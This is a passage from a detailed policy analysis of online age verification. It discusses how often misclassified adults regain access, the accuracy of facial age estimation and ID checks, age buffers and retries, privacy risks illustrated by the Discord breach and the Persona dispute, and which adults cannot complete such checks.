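Complaint counts call for the same caution. In the first three months of the Australian rules, eSafety received over 760 public submissions and enquiries. Some came from people concerned that platforms were blocking users aged 16 or over, but eSafety saw no sign of a widespread problem. If 1% of the 4.7 million affected accounts had belonged to users aged 16 or over, that would be 47,000 accounts, and most of their owners would presumably have complained to the platform or not at all.

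eSafety may still be right. It also has confidential data from the platforms, and the platforms seem to have missed many children. In its survey of 898 parents, 66.8% of those whose child still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked the child to verify their age. Platforms that flag too few children may also flag few older users by mistake.

Research on public benefits suggests that people with a valid claim often don't pursue it, so a low appeal rate may not mean that few adults were misclassified. Herd and Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) describes how people who are entitled to help can miss out because they have to learn about a programme, deal with its paperwork, and put up with stress or stigma. Misclassified adults face milder versions of all three. This research can't supply a percentage for age checks, however, because benefits applications can take weeks and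 applicants can't switch to another provider, as a misclassified adult may be able to do.

### The missing figure

OpenAI, Discord and the British and Australian regulators don't appear to have published the share of misclassified adults who regain full access. The regulators hold more data than they release. *ID verification statistics*, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, explains that Ofcom generally can't disclose what it learns about a business without that business's consent. eSafety is withholding figures for individual platforms while it investigates them.

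But the regulators may not have the data to publish the restoration rate. Only six of the 32 services told Ofcom how many appeals they upheld. Ofcom told services to start monitoring their appeal numbers.

A platform could work out the rate by taking every account it flags in one month and following each one for, say, 90 days. It would need to record how many of these users saw the notice, started the check, finished it and passed, and how many stopped using the service. It should count people rather than attempts, and report the results for each method separately.

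Estimating how many flagged users are adults is the hard part, because users who never start the check never prove their age. The platform could pay an outside research group to establish the ages of a random sample of flagged users, including those who ignored the normal check, and to report only the totals.

Suppose the platform flags 10,000 accounts, and 150 of a sample of 500 belong to adults. That implies about 3,000 adults in total. If 1,300 users pass the normal check and an audit suggests that 100 of them are minors, then 1,200 of the 3,000 adults have regained access, a restoration rate of 40%. With a sample of 500, chance alone could put the true rate between about 35% and 46%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't correct for adults who ignored both the check and the researchers, whose absence from the sample could make the restoration rate look too high.

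## How reliable are selfie and ID checks as a second test?

Adults who finish the check can still fail it, which lowers g in the formula. The risk of failing a selfie check depends mostly on the adult's age. A 45-year-old will nearly always pass, but a 19-year-old may well fail, because many services accept only faces that look several years older than 18. An ID check avoids this problem, though it can reject adults for reasons unrelated to age.

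### How software gets an age from a face

Facial age estimation software learns from photos labelled with each person's age, then estimates the age of the person in a new photo as a number such as 22.4. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes software the researchers built. The software finds the face, locates the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that these points sit in standard positions. A neural network then estimates the person's age from the aligned picture. When the researchers left out the alignment, the average error on their Indian test photos rose from 2.9 to 3.8 years.

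That average, the mean absolute error, is the number of years by which a typical estimate misses in either direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published results for this kind of software in 2014, when the best algorithm had an average error of 4.3 years on about six million photos. By 2024, the lowest error on the same set of visa photos was 3.1 years, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's report on its current test. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports an average error of 2.3 years for the top algorithm in NIST's November 2026 update, with 71% of its estimates within three years of the person's age.

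Errors for young adults vary a lot between algorithms. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's report, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on photos from US immigration offices. The range was similar on webcam photos from border crossings, which probably look more like selfies, but many algorithms did worse on them. One of those algorithms couldn't produce an estimate for 4% of the webcam photos. Persona, which runs OpenAI's check, isn't among the developers in that edition, so its software may be better or worse than the algorithms tested.

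The average error also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST test, calls the average only a generic indicator because errors can be lopsided. Athar and colleagues found that their software tended to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. The overestimate for under-20s was 0.3 years on Indian enrolment photos but about five years on two collections of celebrity photos. This bias helps both 19-year-olds and 17-year-olds pass an age check.

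### What an age buffer does to young adults

No software can reliably distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. If a service accepted everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more, and the estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, it would refuse about half of the people who had just turned 18 and accept about half of those about to turn 18.

An age buffer lets fewer minors through but refuses more adults. If a service requires an estimate of at least 25, a 17-year-old passes only when the software overestimates their age by more than seven years. NIST calls this rule Challenge-25. Anyone whose estimate is below 25 has to prove their age another way, usually with an ID.

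The table shows how many people of each age would pass, using Hanaoka and colleagues' figures for immigration office photos. It covers Regula's algorithm, which had the lowest average error for young adults on these photos, and the algorithm from Yoti, a well-known supplier of age checks.

| Actual age | Regula, estimate of 25 needed | Regula, estimate of 28 needed | Yoti, estimate of 25 needed | Yoti, estimate of 28 needed |
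|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 7.6% | 1.9% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 24.2% | 7.3% |

NIST labels every pass in this table a false positive because it also uses the figures for an age limit of 21. With a limit of 18, passes by 18-, 19- and 20-year-olds are correct. But 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds need a further check with Regula's algorithm and a buffer of 25.

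More accurate software helps young adults only if the service uses it to shrink the buffer. With the threshold at 25, perfect software would refuse every adult under 25, because it would estimate their ages correctly. Yoti's algorithm passes twice as many 19-year-olds as Regula's because it more often overestimates age by a wide margin, and for the same reason it passes almost three times as many 17-year-olds.

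Adults' chances of passing a selfie age check improve slowly with age. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that when the threshold is set at 25, the share of 24-year-olds who pass can be as low as about 51%, depending on sex and region of birth.

Averages over all adults greatly understate how often the buffer refuses young adults. If every age from 18 to 71 counts equally, Regula's algorithm refuses 12.6% of adults at a threshold of 25 and 19.0% at 28, because most people in that range are far too old for the buffer to affect them. A service whose misclassified adults were mostly 18 to 20 would refuse about nine in ten of them.

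In the worked example, starting the check was worthwhile on average only if more than about 11% of starters succeeded. With Regula's algorithm and a buffer of 25, the success rate for 18- and 19-year-olds is lower than that, so if the service offered them only a selfie check, they would on average be slightly worse off than with no check.

Some services must be using smaller buffers. Almost everyone who completed Discord's check passed, most of them with a face scan, which would be very unlikely if Discord required an estimated age of 25 and had many users aged 18 to 24. However, its figures may include people who failed the scan and then passed with an ID. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the estimated age a user needs to pass.

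### Why the two tests fail on the same people

Age prediction errors and selfie check errors are almost certainly not independent. A 19-year-old student probably uses a chatbot much as a 17-year-old does, and also looks like one. So if age prediction misclassifies 3% of adults and a selfie check rejects 12% of adults, the share who fail both is probably higher than the 0.36% you get by multiplying the two rates.

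Suppose a service has 10,000 adult users, of whom 500 are aged 18 to 20. Its software flags 40% of the 18-to-20-year-olds and 1% of the older adults as minors. Of those flagged, the selfie check then rejects 92% of the younger group and 8% of the older group.

| Age group | Adults | Flagged by age prediction | Flagged and refused by the selfie check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 500 | 200 | 184 |
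| Over 20 | 9,500 | 95 | 8 |
| All | 10,000 | 295 | 192 |

If all 10,000 adults took the selfie check, it would refuse about 12% of them, but it refuses 65% of the 295 whom the software has flagged. As a result, 192 adults fail both tests, instead of the roughly 36 who would if the errors were independent.

The flag rates in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have published how often both tests fail on the same adult. NIST's evaluation covers only age estimation, not fallback checks. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because both tests are more likely to fail on younger adults.

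Selfie checks are much more reliable for older adults. If the software flags a 40-year-old teacher as a minor for asking about homework, a selfie should easily correct the mistake, because it tests the teacher's appearance instead. Selfie checks can therefore work very well for the adults whose ages the software underestimates most, but poorly for people who are only just adults.

### How an ID check can reject an adult

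An ID check uses a date of birth instead of a guess, so it doesn't matter how young the person looks. But the checker has to establish that the document is genuine, read the date, and confirm that the document belongs to the person using it. An adult has to get through every step. If 95% passed the document step, 99% the date step and 97% the face match, 91% would pass overall. (These rates are also invented, as reliable public figures for wrongly rejected adults are hard to find.)

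Software typically identifies the type of document, then checks for the expected layout and security features and for signs of tampering. Glare, worn print or a cropped corner can make a real licence look suspicious, and the software may not recognise an unusual design. Some rejections don't involve any doubt about age. OpenAI requires a valid ID, which presumably rules out an expired passport, although an expired passport proves a date of birth as well as a current one.

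Reading the date is easier, but a mistake can matter for people who have just turned 18. An American born on March 4, 2008 might have a licence that gives the date as 03/04/2008. If the software read this as 3 April, it would treat them as 17 for almost a month after their 18th birthday. The same mistake wouldn't change the result for anyone a few years older.

In the last step, face recognition software scores how closely the selfie matches the ID photo, and the service sets the minimum score needed to pass. Raising that minimum stops more people who are using somebody else's ID, but it also rejects more rightful owners.

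Young adults may also have trouble, because a 19-year-old's passport photo can date from when they were 15. The software has become very good under ordinary conditions. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leading algorithms now perform about equally well on established benchmarks, and that developers increasingly compete on handling harder images and reducing differences between demographic groups. Selfies taken in dark rooms and old licence photos probably count as harder images.

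Both selfie and ID checks usually also test whether a live person is in front of the camera, rather than a picture of one. Hanaoka notes that real systems generally need this step, but the NIST age test doesn't include it. Adults can fail this step, and NIST's figures don't include those failures. But the NIST report also leaves out interactive sessions, in which someone can move into better light and try again.

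Despite all these steps, an ID check can restore access for most of the adults who fail a selfie check. In the example above, the selfie check restored access for only 16 of the 200 flagged adults aged 18 to 20. If 70% of the remaining 184 go on to an ID check and 91% of those pass, another 117 regain access, raising the group's success rate from 8% to about 67%. Ofcom's figures also support this, since photo IDs had a higher pass rate than face scans, though minors may account for some of the gap.

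### Sending only borderline cases to an ID check

A service doesn't have to ask everyone who looks under 25 for an ID. Athar and colleagues tested a narrower rule for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which holds about 1.5 billion identities. Some applicants give a false date of birth to qualify for things like voting or a pension, and staff can't examine every application closely.

Under this rule, the software treats a person as an adult if their estimated age is at least a set margin above 18, and as a minor if it is more than that margin below 18. Everyone in between, which with a margin of 1.8 years means estimates between 16.2 and 19.8, goes to document verification. The researchers tried the rule on a test set of 283,515 photos.

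| Margin on each side of 18 | Minors judged to be adults | Adults judged to be minors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 2.35% |
| 1.8 years | 2.15% | 0.78% |
| 2.9 years | about 1% | 0.38% |

The 1.8-year margin cut both kinds of error by more than 60%. The study applied the same method to age limits of 5 and 60. Across the three limits, between 1% and 9% of cases needed document verification, a much smaller burden than checking the documents of nearly every adult under 25.

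But the test covered people from infancy to age 75, most of whom are easy to classify. If the adults were spread evenly across the ages from 18 to 75, and all the mistakes involved those aged 18 to 20, the 0.78% error rate would be about 15% for this group. Likewise, if the minors were spread evenly by age and all their errors involved 16- and 17-year-olds, 2.15% would become about 19%. The true rates near 18 are probably lower, because some mistakes will involve people further from the limit, but they must be well above the rates in the table. A service that followed this rule would accept many more 17-year-olds than one that required an estimate of 25.

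The study has other weaknesses. The researchers chose the 2.9-year margin using the same photos on which they tested it, which makes the result look better than it should. They also treated the date of birth on record as correct, even though the system is meant to catch false ones. Five of the seven researchers work for the authority that runs Aadhaar, so an outside test would be useful.

The software would only compare its age estimate with the date of birth on the application, and a human operator would review any serious conflict. Applicants could contest the flag, and their enrolment would go ahead during the review, which makes w very small in the formula. By contrast, an adult whom OpenAI has moved into the teen mode stays there until the check succeeds.

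### Minors who pass

When a correctly flagged minor passes the check, the result is a false negative. With Regula's algorithm and a buffer of 25, this would happen to about 24 out of every 1,000 flagged 17-year-olds who took one selfie check, and to one in 1,000 14-year-olds. The weakest algorithm in the same edition of the NIST report estimated that 52% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, so a wide buffer alone does not ensure that minors fail the check.

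The best results may have improved slightly since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate of wrong acceptances under Challenge-25 was 1.7% in May 2026. It doesn't specify the ages covered, and the margin of error is one percentage point either way, so performance may not have changed.

On a real service, the rate is probably higher than in these tests. NIST uses official photos, for which people had little reason to make themselves look older, and its report doesn't measure the effect of disguises or cosmetics. The minors who try a check also probably look older than a random sample of minors, because teenagers who often pass for adults have more reason to try, and 17-year-olds probably want the adult version more than 13-year-olds do.

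ID checks should stop more minors, because a minor's own document gives their real age. Some minors will still pass by using someone else's document or a fake one that the checker fails to catch. Lueks and colleagues explain that European Commission guidelines judge age checks partly by how hard they are to circumvent, particularly for minors, and treat easily bypassed methods as ineffective.

A pass can also have lasting effects. Because OpenAI stops predicting the age of verified users, a 15-year-old who passes once could keep the adult version until they really are 18, however childish their messages. (A service therefore has to count such passes when it chooses its threshold.)

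### What repeated attempts change

eSafety is concerned about platforms that allow more than ten attempts, since repeated attempts make a minor more likely to pass. If a minor has a 10% chance of passing each time, the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of passing at least once is 41%. With ten attempts, it rises to 65%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent. At the other extreme, one minor in ten might pass every time and the other nine never, so the total would stay at 10% however many retries were allowed. The actual figure is probably between these extremes. If a fifth of minors had a 40% chance of passing per attempt and the rest had a 2.5% chance, 10% would still pass on a single try, but 28% would pass within five.

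NIST has some evidence on how much of the error persists. It ran age estimation software on 1,991 photos of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost every day since 2000. The six algorithms in the original report nearly always overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and the gap often lasted for the whole period. But estimates also differed by about one to three years on average between photos taken on consecutive days, depending on the algorithm. In another test, estimates changed within a single minute of video as a man talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses.

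So a retry can correct for an unlucky expression, but not for a face that consistently looks older or younger than it is. Kalina is only one person. But NIST also tried giving the software an earlier photo of the same person along with their age in it, and Hanaoka's slides show that this reduced the average error of one algorithm from 3.0 to 2.0 years and that of another from 3.0 to 2.6. The gains suggest that part of the error belongs to the individual face. (An age check couldn't easily use this trick, since a service that knew someone's age in a dated photo would already know roughly when they were born.)

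Retries help adults as well. If attempts were independent, five tries with Regula's algorithm at a threshold of 25 would raise a 19-year-old's chance of passing from 7.6% to 33%, and a 17-year-old's from 2.4% to 11%. A service that allows five attempts and accepts any pass is in effect using the highest of five estimates. If a person's estimates vary randomly with a standard deviation of two years, the highest of five will average 2.3 years above their usual estimate, which is about a third of the seven-year buffer between 18 and 25.

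A service could instead average the five estimates, which would reduce random error without favouring high results. It could also offer an ID check after one or two failed selfies, because another selfie would do little to help an adult who always looks 17, while a driving licence would show their correct date of birth.

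## What personal data does the check put at risk?

An ID check works best for many young adults who fail a selfie check, but it requires the most sensitive data. A photo of a driving licence typically shows a name, a face, a date of birth and a home address. The risk depends on where the photo goes, how long it stays there and what the service receives after the check.

### Sending images to a vendor

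When ChatGPT users verify their age, their selfie or ID goes to Persona, which deletes it within seven days of the verification, according to OpenAI. OpenAI keeps only a date of birth or an age estimate. A breach of OpenAI's systems might therefore expose a user's date of birth along with their chats, but not their selfie or ID. A breach of Persona might expose the selfie or ID of anyone who had verified their age in the previous week.

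OpenAI seems to have chosen the seven days itself. Song (2026), Persona's chief executive, explains in *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices* that the businesses that use Persona decide how long to keep biometric data, up to a maximum of three years. He says the company advises deleting data immediately unless regulations require otherwise. Celeste (2026), a security researcher who uses that name, wrote in *the watchers, pt. 2* in February 2026 that OpenAI publicly gave a period of up to a year. That may have been an older policy or one for another kind of verification.

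The longer a vendor keeps IDs, the more there are to steal. Suppose 10,000 people a day send in an ID. A thief who copied everything in storage would get 70,000 IDs if the vendor kept them for a week, and almost 11 million if it kept them for three years. If the vendor deleted each ID immediately, there would be almost nothing to copy at any one moment, but a thief who had access for two days could still collect 20,000 IDs as they arrived.

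### Keeping the image on the device, or sharing only an age group

On-device age estimation software runs on the user's phone or computer, and the app sends only the result. Discord says its face scans work this way and that neither it nor its vendors receive the scans, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026).

The drawback is that the service has to trust a result from a device the user controls, so a technically skilled teenager might be able to send a false pass. By contrast, Persona's general security principle is to treat every request its servers receive from a browser or device as potentially hostile, according to its director of security (Harris, 2026, *Post-incident review*).

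On-device estimation also does little to protect the youngest adults' data, because most of them would fail a scan with a wide age buffer and then have to send an ID to someone.

An age-only credential can reduce the personal data that users have to share. It is reusable and contains only a digitally signed statement that the user is over 18, so other services don't see a name, face or date of birth. The company or public body that issues it still handles the user's identity document, but the user doesn't have to show that document to every service. If the statement is identical every time, services could use it to track the user between sites, so a well-designed digital wallet presents a new one to each site.

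Persona offers something similar called Relay. According to Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy*, Relay sends the business a result such as "pass" or "fail", and Persona deletes all the personal data once the request is complete. Persona presumably still learns which business requested the check. A "double-blind" system would hide that too. Biometric Update quotes Song as saying that Persona ideally shouldn't know what the people it checks are doing.

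| Design | Who receives the image | What the service receives | When the image goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's check for ChatGPT | Persona | Date of birth or estimated age | Within seven days |
| On-device face scan, as Discord describes it | Nobody | Age | It never leaves the device |
| Age-only credential, such as Relay | The issuer or checker | Pass or fail | With Relay, once the request is complete |

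### The Discord breach

In October 2025, Discord disclosed that an intruder had obtained customer support data and was trying to extort a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the intruder may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Discord says a vendor had used these photos to review age-related appeals.

The intruder may also have obtained names, usernames, email and IP addresses, purchase histories, the last four digits of credit card numbers, and messages to support agents. Discord says the breach didn't expose passwords, full card numbers or users' messages on the platform itself. It cut off the vendor's access, told the police and data protection authorities, and emailed the people affected.

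The attackers claimed to have far more ID photos, 2,185,151 in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. They also claimed to have data on 5.5 million users, and to have spent 58 hours in the system after getting in through an outsourced support agent's account (TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*). But they weren't sure how many IDs they had. Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) reports that they estimated there were about 521,000 age-verification tickets, or requests to the support team.

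A Discord spokesperson called the attackers' numbers incorrect and part of the extortion attempt, according to Greig's *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach*. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted a ransom, but Discord also had a reason to give a low estimate after its users' IDs were exposed.

The two figures can't describe the same set of photos, because 2.2 million photos from 70,000 people would be about 31 per person, and the front and back of a card plus a selfie make only three. The attackers' own figures are more consistent with each other, at about four photos per ticket, but they could still be false.

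In June 2026, Discord had still acknowledged only one figure for the data breach, 70,000, according to SC Media's *Discord data breach claim filed with Maine AG raises red flags* (2026). A notice filed in Maine gave a figure of over 10 million, but the filer used a personal Gmail address and a placeholder phone number.

Discord blamed 5CA, an outside customer service company. 5CA denied being hacked and said that the incident happened outside its systems and that it had never handled government IDs for Discord (Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked*). 5CA suggested that "human error" was the likely cause, according to Cyber Daily's *Third party named by Discord over ID breach* (2025). Zendesk, which makes customer support software, told SecurityWeek that its own systems were secure.

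The denials about hacking may all be accurate. If the attackers logged in to Discord's ticketing system through a support agent's account, they didn't need to break into 5CA or Zendesk. But 5CA's claim that it never handled IDs is hard to reconcile with Discord's account of how its vendor reviewed appeals, and no public evidence seems to settle the disagreement.

Whatever the true number, the ID photos came from people who had contested a decision about their age. Some were presumably adults whom Discord had misclassified, and others were minors or borderline cases. Adults whose age Discord had never questioned had no reason to send an ID with an appeal. The appeals process had therefore collected some of the system's most sensitive data, partly from people the system had already misclassified.

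It also kept that data in a general support system, where a photo of someone's passport can sit next to their username and messages, so a thief could learn who is behind a pseudonym. Discord has since moved age checks to specialist vendors, but the problem can recur wherever support staff deal with people who fail the check. If a ChatGPT user who had run out of attempts emailed a passport photo to OpenAI's support team, the seven-day deletion promise wouldn't cover it.

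### The dispute over Persona

On 16 February 2026, Celeste and two other researchers reported finding Persona's code on a publicly accessible server. PC Gamer quotes them as describing 53 megabytes of unprotected files on a US government endpoint. The files were source maps, which turn a website's compressed code back into readable code.

Persona confirmed this part. Harris writes that the company took the test server down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post, and admits it had no clear policy against leaving source maps there. He says the server held no customer data, and that any visitor's browser downloads the same code in compressed form. If he is right, this was much less serious than the Discord breach, because it exposed no selfies or IDs.

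The argument was mostly about what the code does. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), it listed 269 checks, including one that compares a selfie with photos of politicians and other public figures, and one for "suspicious" faces that doesn't explain what makes a face suspicious. The code shows what Persona's software can do for some customer, but not what it does with a ChatGPT user's selfie. Persona later told Malwarebytes, a security company, that no customer uses all 269 checks (Malwarebytes, *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

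The researchers also found a web address containing "openai-watchlistdb" in public records going back to November 2023. In emails that Celeste published in full, Song wrote that this service compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stores nothing and doesn't process faces. Celeste found the explanation plausible but couldn't verify it.

Persona then had Trail of Bits, a security firm, review its code for three engineering weeks. Song reports that the firm found no evidence that the watchlist service did more than match personal details against public sources, though those details now included addresses. The reviewers had no access to customer data, and Song concedes that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code.

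Other allegations have less evidence behind them. The test server was called "onyx", which is also the name of a surveillance product that US immigration enforcement has used. Celeste's team found no reference to the product or the agency in the code, and Persona says an engineer named the server after a Pokémon. Some people online claimed that Persona passes ChatGPT users' data to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Persona's software has a feature for filing reports there, but Song says that only financial institutions use it and that no OpenAI data goes through it.

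Discord and Persona both told Gioino that their UK trial had lasted less than a month and ended before the researchers found the exposed code. If that's right, the split wasn't a reaction to the discovery. Discord said separately that Persona didn't meet its new requirement for face scans to run entirely on the device.

Discord had promised that vendors would delete IDs quickly, in most cases immediately, but an archived help page for the trial gave a limit of seven days. Both statements can be true if seven days was the maximum, but people deciding whether to send a passport need to know the maximum.

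### Counting privacy in the cost of the check

In the formula for residual harm, privacy risk is part of k, the burden the check places on everyone who starts it. The expected privacy harm is the probability that the data is exposed multiplied by the harm if it is. Suppose exposing an ID causes 500 units of harm, five times as much as staying restricted, and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm is then 5 units, half of the 10 that the worked example uses for k.

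The formula accounts for distrust through s, the share of misclassified adults who start the check. Those who decline avoid the privacy risk but still bear the full harm of the restriction, so a separate term for distrust would count that harm twice.

If a better design lowered the risk of exposure to 0.1%, k would fall to 5.5 and the check would remove 42.3% of the harm instead of 39.6%. If the better design also raised s from 0.6 to 0.7, the figure would be about 49%. Most of the gain would therefore come from adults who had previously been too wary to try. (A company could also raise s with reassuring language and leave the risk where it was, which would be a much worse way to get the same completion rate.)

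The probability of exposure is hard to estimate because Discord doesn't appear to have published how many people sent an ID with an appeal. If the attackers' 521,000 tickets each came from a different person who had sent one, 70,000 would be about 13% of them, close to the 14% at which the check in this example would do more harm than good on average. But this calculation combines figures from two parties who dispute each other's numbers, and the security of a support inbox is a poor guide to that of a specialist vendor.

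The harm from exposure also varies from person to person. Someone who posts under their real name may have to do little more than replace a document, while an abuse survivor who uses an alias could be in danger. Covering the ID number, as OpenAI allows, reduces the risk of identity theft but doesn't help someone who needs to hide their name or face.

### The critics' case

Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* (2025) calls the Discord breach a reminder that age verification is fundamentally broken in its privacy and security. EFF (2026) expects identity data to leak eventually through hacks, misconfigurations or retention mistakes, and points out that audits are limited.

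EFF also argues that checks discourage people from speaking freely even when no data leaks. People who worry that someone could trace their words to their ID may say less or stop using the service. EFF wants services to stop adopting these checks where the law doesn't require them.

Designs that collect less data avoid much of the risk of breaches. A face scan can't be stolen from a vendor that never received it, and a service that receives only an "over 18" result has no ID to leak. Even EFF calls Discord's move to specialist vendors an improvement. The Trail of Bits review partly addresses the complaint about audits, although Persona arranged it and the firm tested a specific set of Persona's claims.

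These designs do less to protect free expression, because an adult who doesn't believe that a scan stays on their phone will still decline it, and most people have no way to check whether it does.

### Is an age estimate biometric data?

The legal protection for a selfie depends partly on whether estimating an age from it counts as processing biometric data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is biometric if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. Stricter rules, which usually mean explicit consent, apply when a company processes such data to identify someone. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2022 that Yoti's age estimation fell outside those stricter rules, but left open whether it produces biometric data.

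Marshalkin (2026) argues in *Position* that facial age estimation doesn't identify the person. Marshalkin, the sole author, discloses working for Sumsub, which makes one of the age estimators in the study. The paper tests whether the intermediate numbers a model computes while estimating age could also identify the person. It compares these numbers for pairs of photos, with each model set to wrongly match 1% of pairs showing different people. On the easiest of three benchmarks, a face recognition system missed 0.23% of the pairs showing the same person, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%.

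Marshalkin's conclusion that the age estimators perform "at or near chance" is too strong for the best of them. Sumsub's own estimator missed 27% of the pairs at this setting, whereas random guessing would miss 99%. Sumsub's estimator did far worse on the harder benchmarks, missing 97% of pairs with large age gaps and 80% of pairs that combined a frontal photo with a profile.

Someone with access to the software could also adapt it to recognise people. When Marshalkin trained an extra component to do this from the numbers inside Sumsub's estimator, it missed 2% of pairs on the easiest benchmark, and 67% and 28% on the other two. Marshalkin argues that this is a new face recognition system, and that ordinary photos also contain identity information without counting as biometric data under the GDPR. This argument is reasonable if the service discards the numbers immediately, but less so if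 it stores them.

Other laws differ in scope. Illinois law covers scans of face geometry, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Marshalkin reports that courts there have applied it whatever the purpose of the scan. A company may therefore be liable even if its model can't identify people. France's regulator avoided the question when it ruled that age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops were neither necessary nor proportionate. It does allow online age estimation if users consent and the processing happens locally.

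The definition also affects what Persona's assurances mean. Song reports that Trail of Bits found no evidence that Persona retains biometric data "as defined by GDPR". An ordinary photo doesn't meet that definition, so the finding doesn't rule out Persona keeping the selfie for a few days, as OpenAI's seven-day limit allows. Anyone who stole the selfie could run face recognition on it, whether or not the age estimate counted as biometric data.

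## Who cannot use the check?

Some adults would accept the privacy risk but still can't complete the check. They may have no accepted document, or one that no longer matches their name or appearance. Others lack a suitable camera or connection, or have a face that the software repeatedly classifies as too young. Young adults are more likely than older ones to have several of these problems at once.

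### Adults without an accepted document

Few American adults lack photo ID altogether, but more lack a current one. The best figures come from research on voting. *New CDCE Survey Shows Millions Lack ID as Voter ID Laws Spread* reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, a research centre at the University of Maryland. VoteRiders, a nonprofit that helps people get ID, used 2020 data to estimate how many adults lacked unexpired ID.

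| What the person lacks | Adult US citizens | Rough share |
|---|---|---|
| Any government photo ID | 2.6 million | 1% |
| Any unexpired government photo ID (2020 data) | over 7 million | 3% |
| A current driving licence | 20.8 million | 9% |
| A licence or state ID card with their current name and address | 34.5 million | 15% |

OpenAI accepts only valid IDs, so the 7 million figure is the closest estimate of how many adults couldn't use its ID check. It may be too high, because nearly 29 million adults had no current licence in the same 2020 data, compared with 20.8 million in the later survey. None of these figures includes immigrants who aren't citizens.

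Some racial and age groups are less likely than others to have a licence. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement found that 18% of Black people and 15% of Hispanic people had no licence. Among Black people aged 18 to 29, the figure was 30%, the highest of any group in the survey. Some of these people will have a passport or a state ID card instead.

The gap among young adults matters most, because a selfie check is least likely to help them. In the earlier example, only 8% of the flagged adults aged 18 to 20 passed it. If all the others then tried an ID check that accepted only licences, and 91% of licence holders passed, 33% of the flagged group would stay restricted if three in ten had no licence. If only one in ten had no licence, 17% would stay restricted.

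The survey also found that over 80% of both Democrats and Republicans support requiring high schools to give state ID cards to students who don't have a licence yet. Students would then have a document at about the age when they might need to prove they are 18.

Worldwide, more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered, so the total is a poor measure of how many adults lack ID. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an ID. The main exception is Sub-Saharan Africa, where the World Bank estimates that around 80% of adults have one, with nine countries below 70%. Women in low-income countries are 8 percentage points less likely than men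 to have an ID (World Bank's *Global Dataset*), and in Niger the gap is about 20 points.

Many adults without an ID don't use chatbots, so they probably make up a smaller share of misclassified users than of the population. For example, about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card, which keeps many of them off the mobile internet.

### Documents that don't match their owner

People change their names when they marry, divorce or transition, and updating their documents may take years. The Movement Advancement Project, a US think tank, also lists misspelt names and other clerical errors. Renewing an expired ID can be hard because the rules may have become stricter since the first one was issued.

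The effect of a mismatch depends on what the checker compares. An age check does not need the sex marker, and comparing the name on the ID with the account name adds little when users can enter any name at sign-up. A service could drop both comparisons without making the check much easier to cheat.

For the same reason, statistics about voting overstate this problem. The University of Maryland's *New Voter ID Laws May Stop Millions From Participating in 2024 Election* reports that 28.6 million Americans have a licence that doesn't show both their current name and their current address. This could keep them from voting in some states, but a licence with an old address still proves a date of birth. People aged 18 to 24 are nearly four times as likely as those over 65 to lack a licence with their current details, and much of that difference presumably comes from young people moving house.

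Appearance is harder to ignore, because the face match stops a teenager from using an older sibling's licence. Someone whose face has changed a lot since the photo, through transition, illness or surgery, may get a low matching score on their own document. EFF warns that ID checks exclude people whose appearance doesn't match their documents. The warning is plausible, but EFF gives no failure rates to show how many adults are affected.

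### Cameras, connections and disability

Some adults can use a chatbot but not its age check, such as someone with an old desktop computer and no webcam, or someone who relies on a shared library computer. An ID check may not help them, because they usually have to photograph the document. An estimated 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet access, according to Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap*, but most of them aren't in this group because they can't reach the chatbot at all.

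A poor camera also makes age estimates less accurate, though how much depends on the software. For people aged 18 to 24, Hanaoka and colleagues found that Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 years on immigration office photos to 4.3 on webcam photos from border crossings, while Regula's rose only from 2.2 to 2.6. They also report that more minors pass on lower-quality photos, so a poor camera doesn't always make people look younger. Glasses increased the error for four of the six algorithms in their original test, so an adult who fails with glasses on might try again without them.

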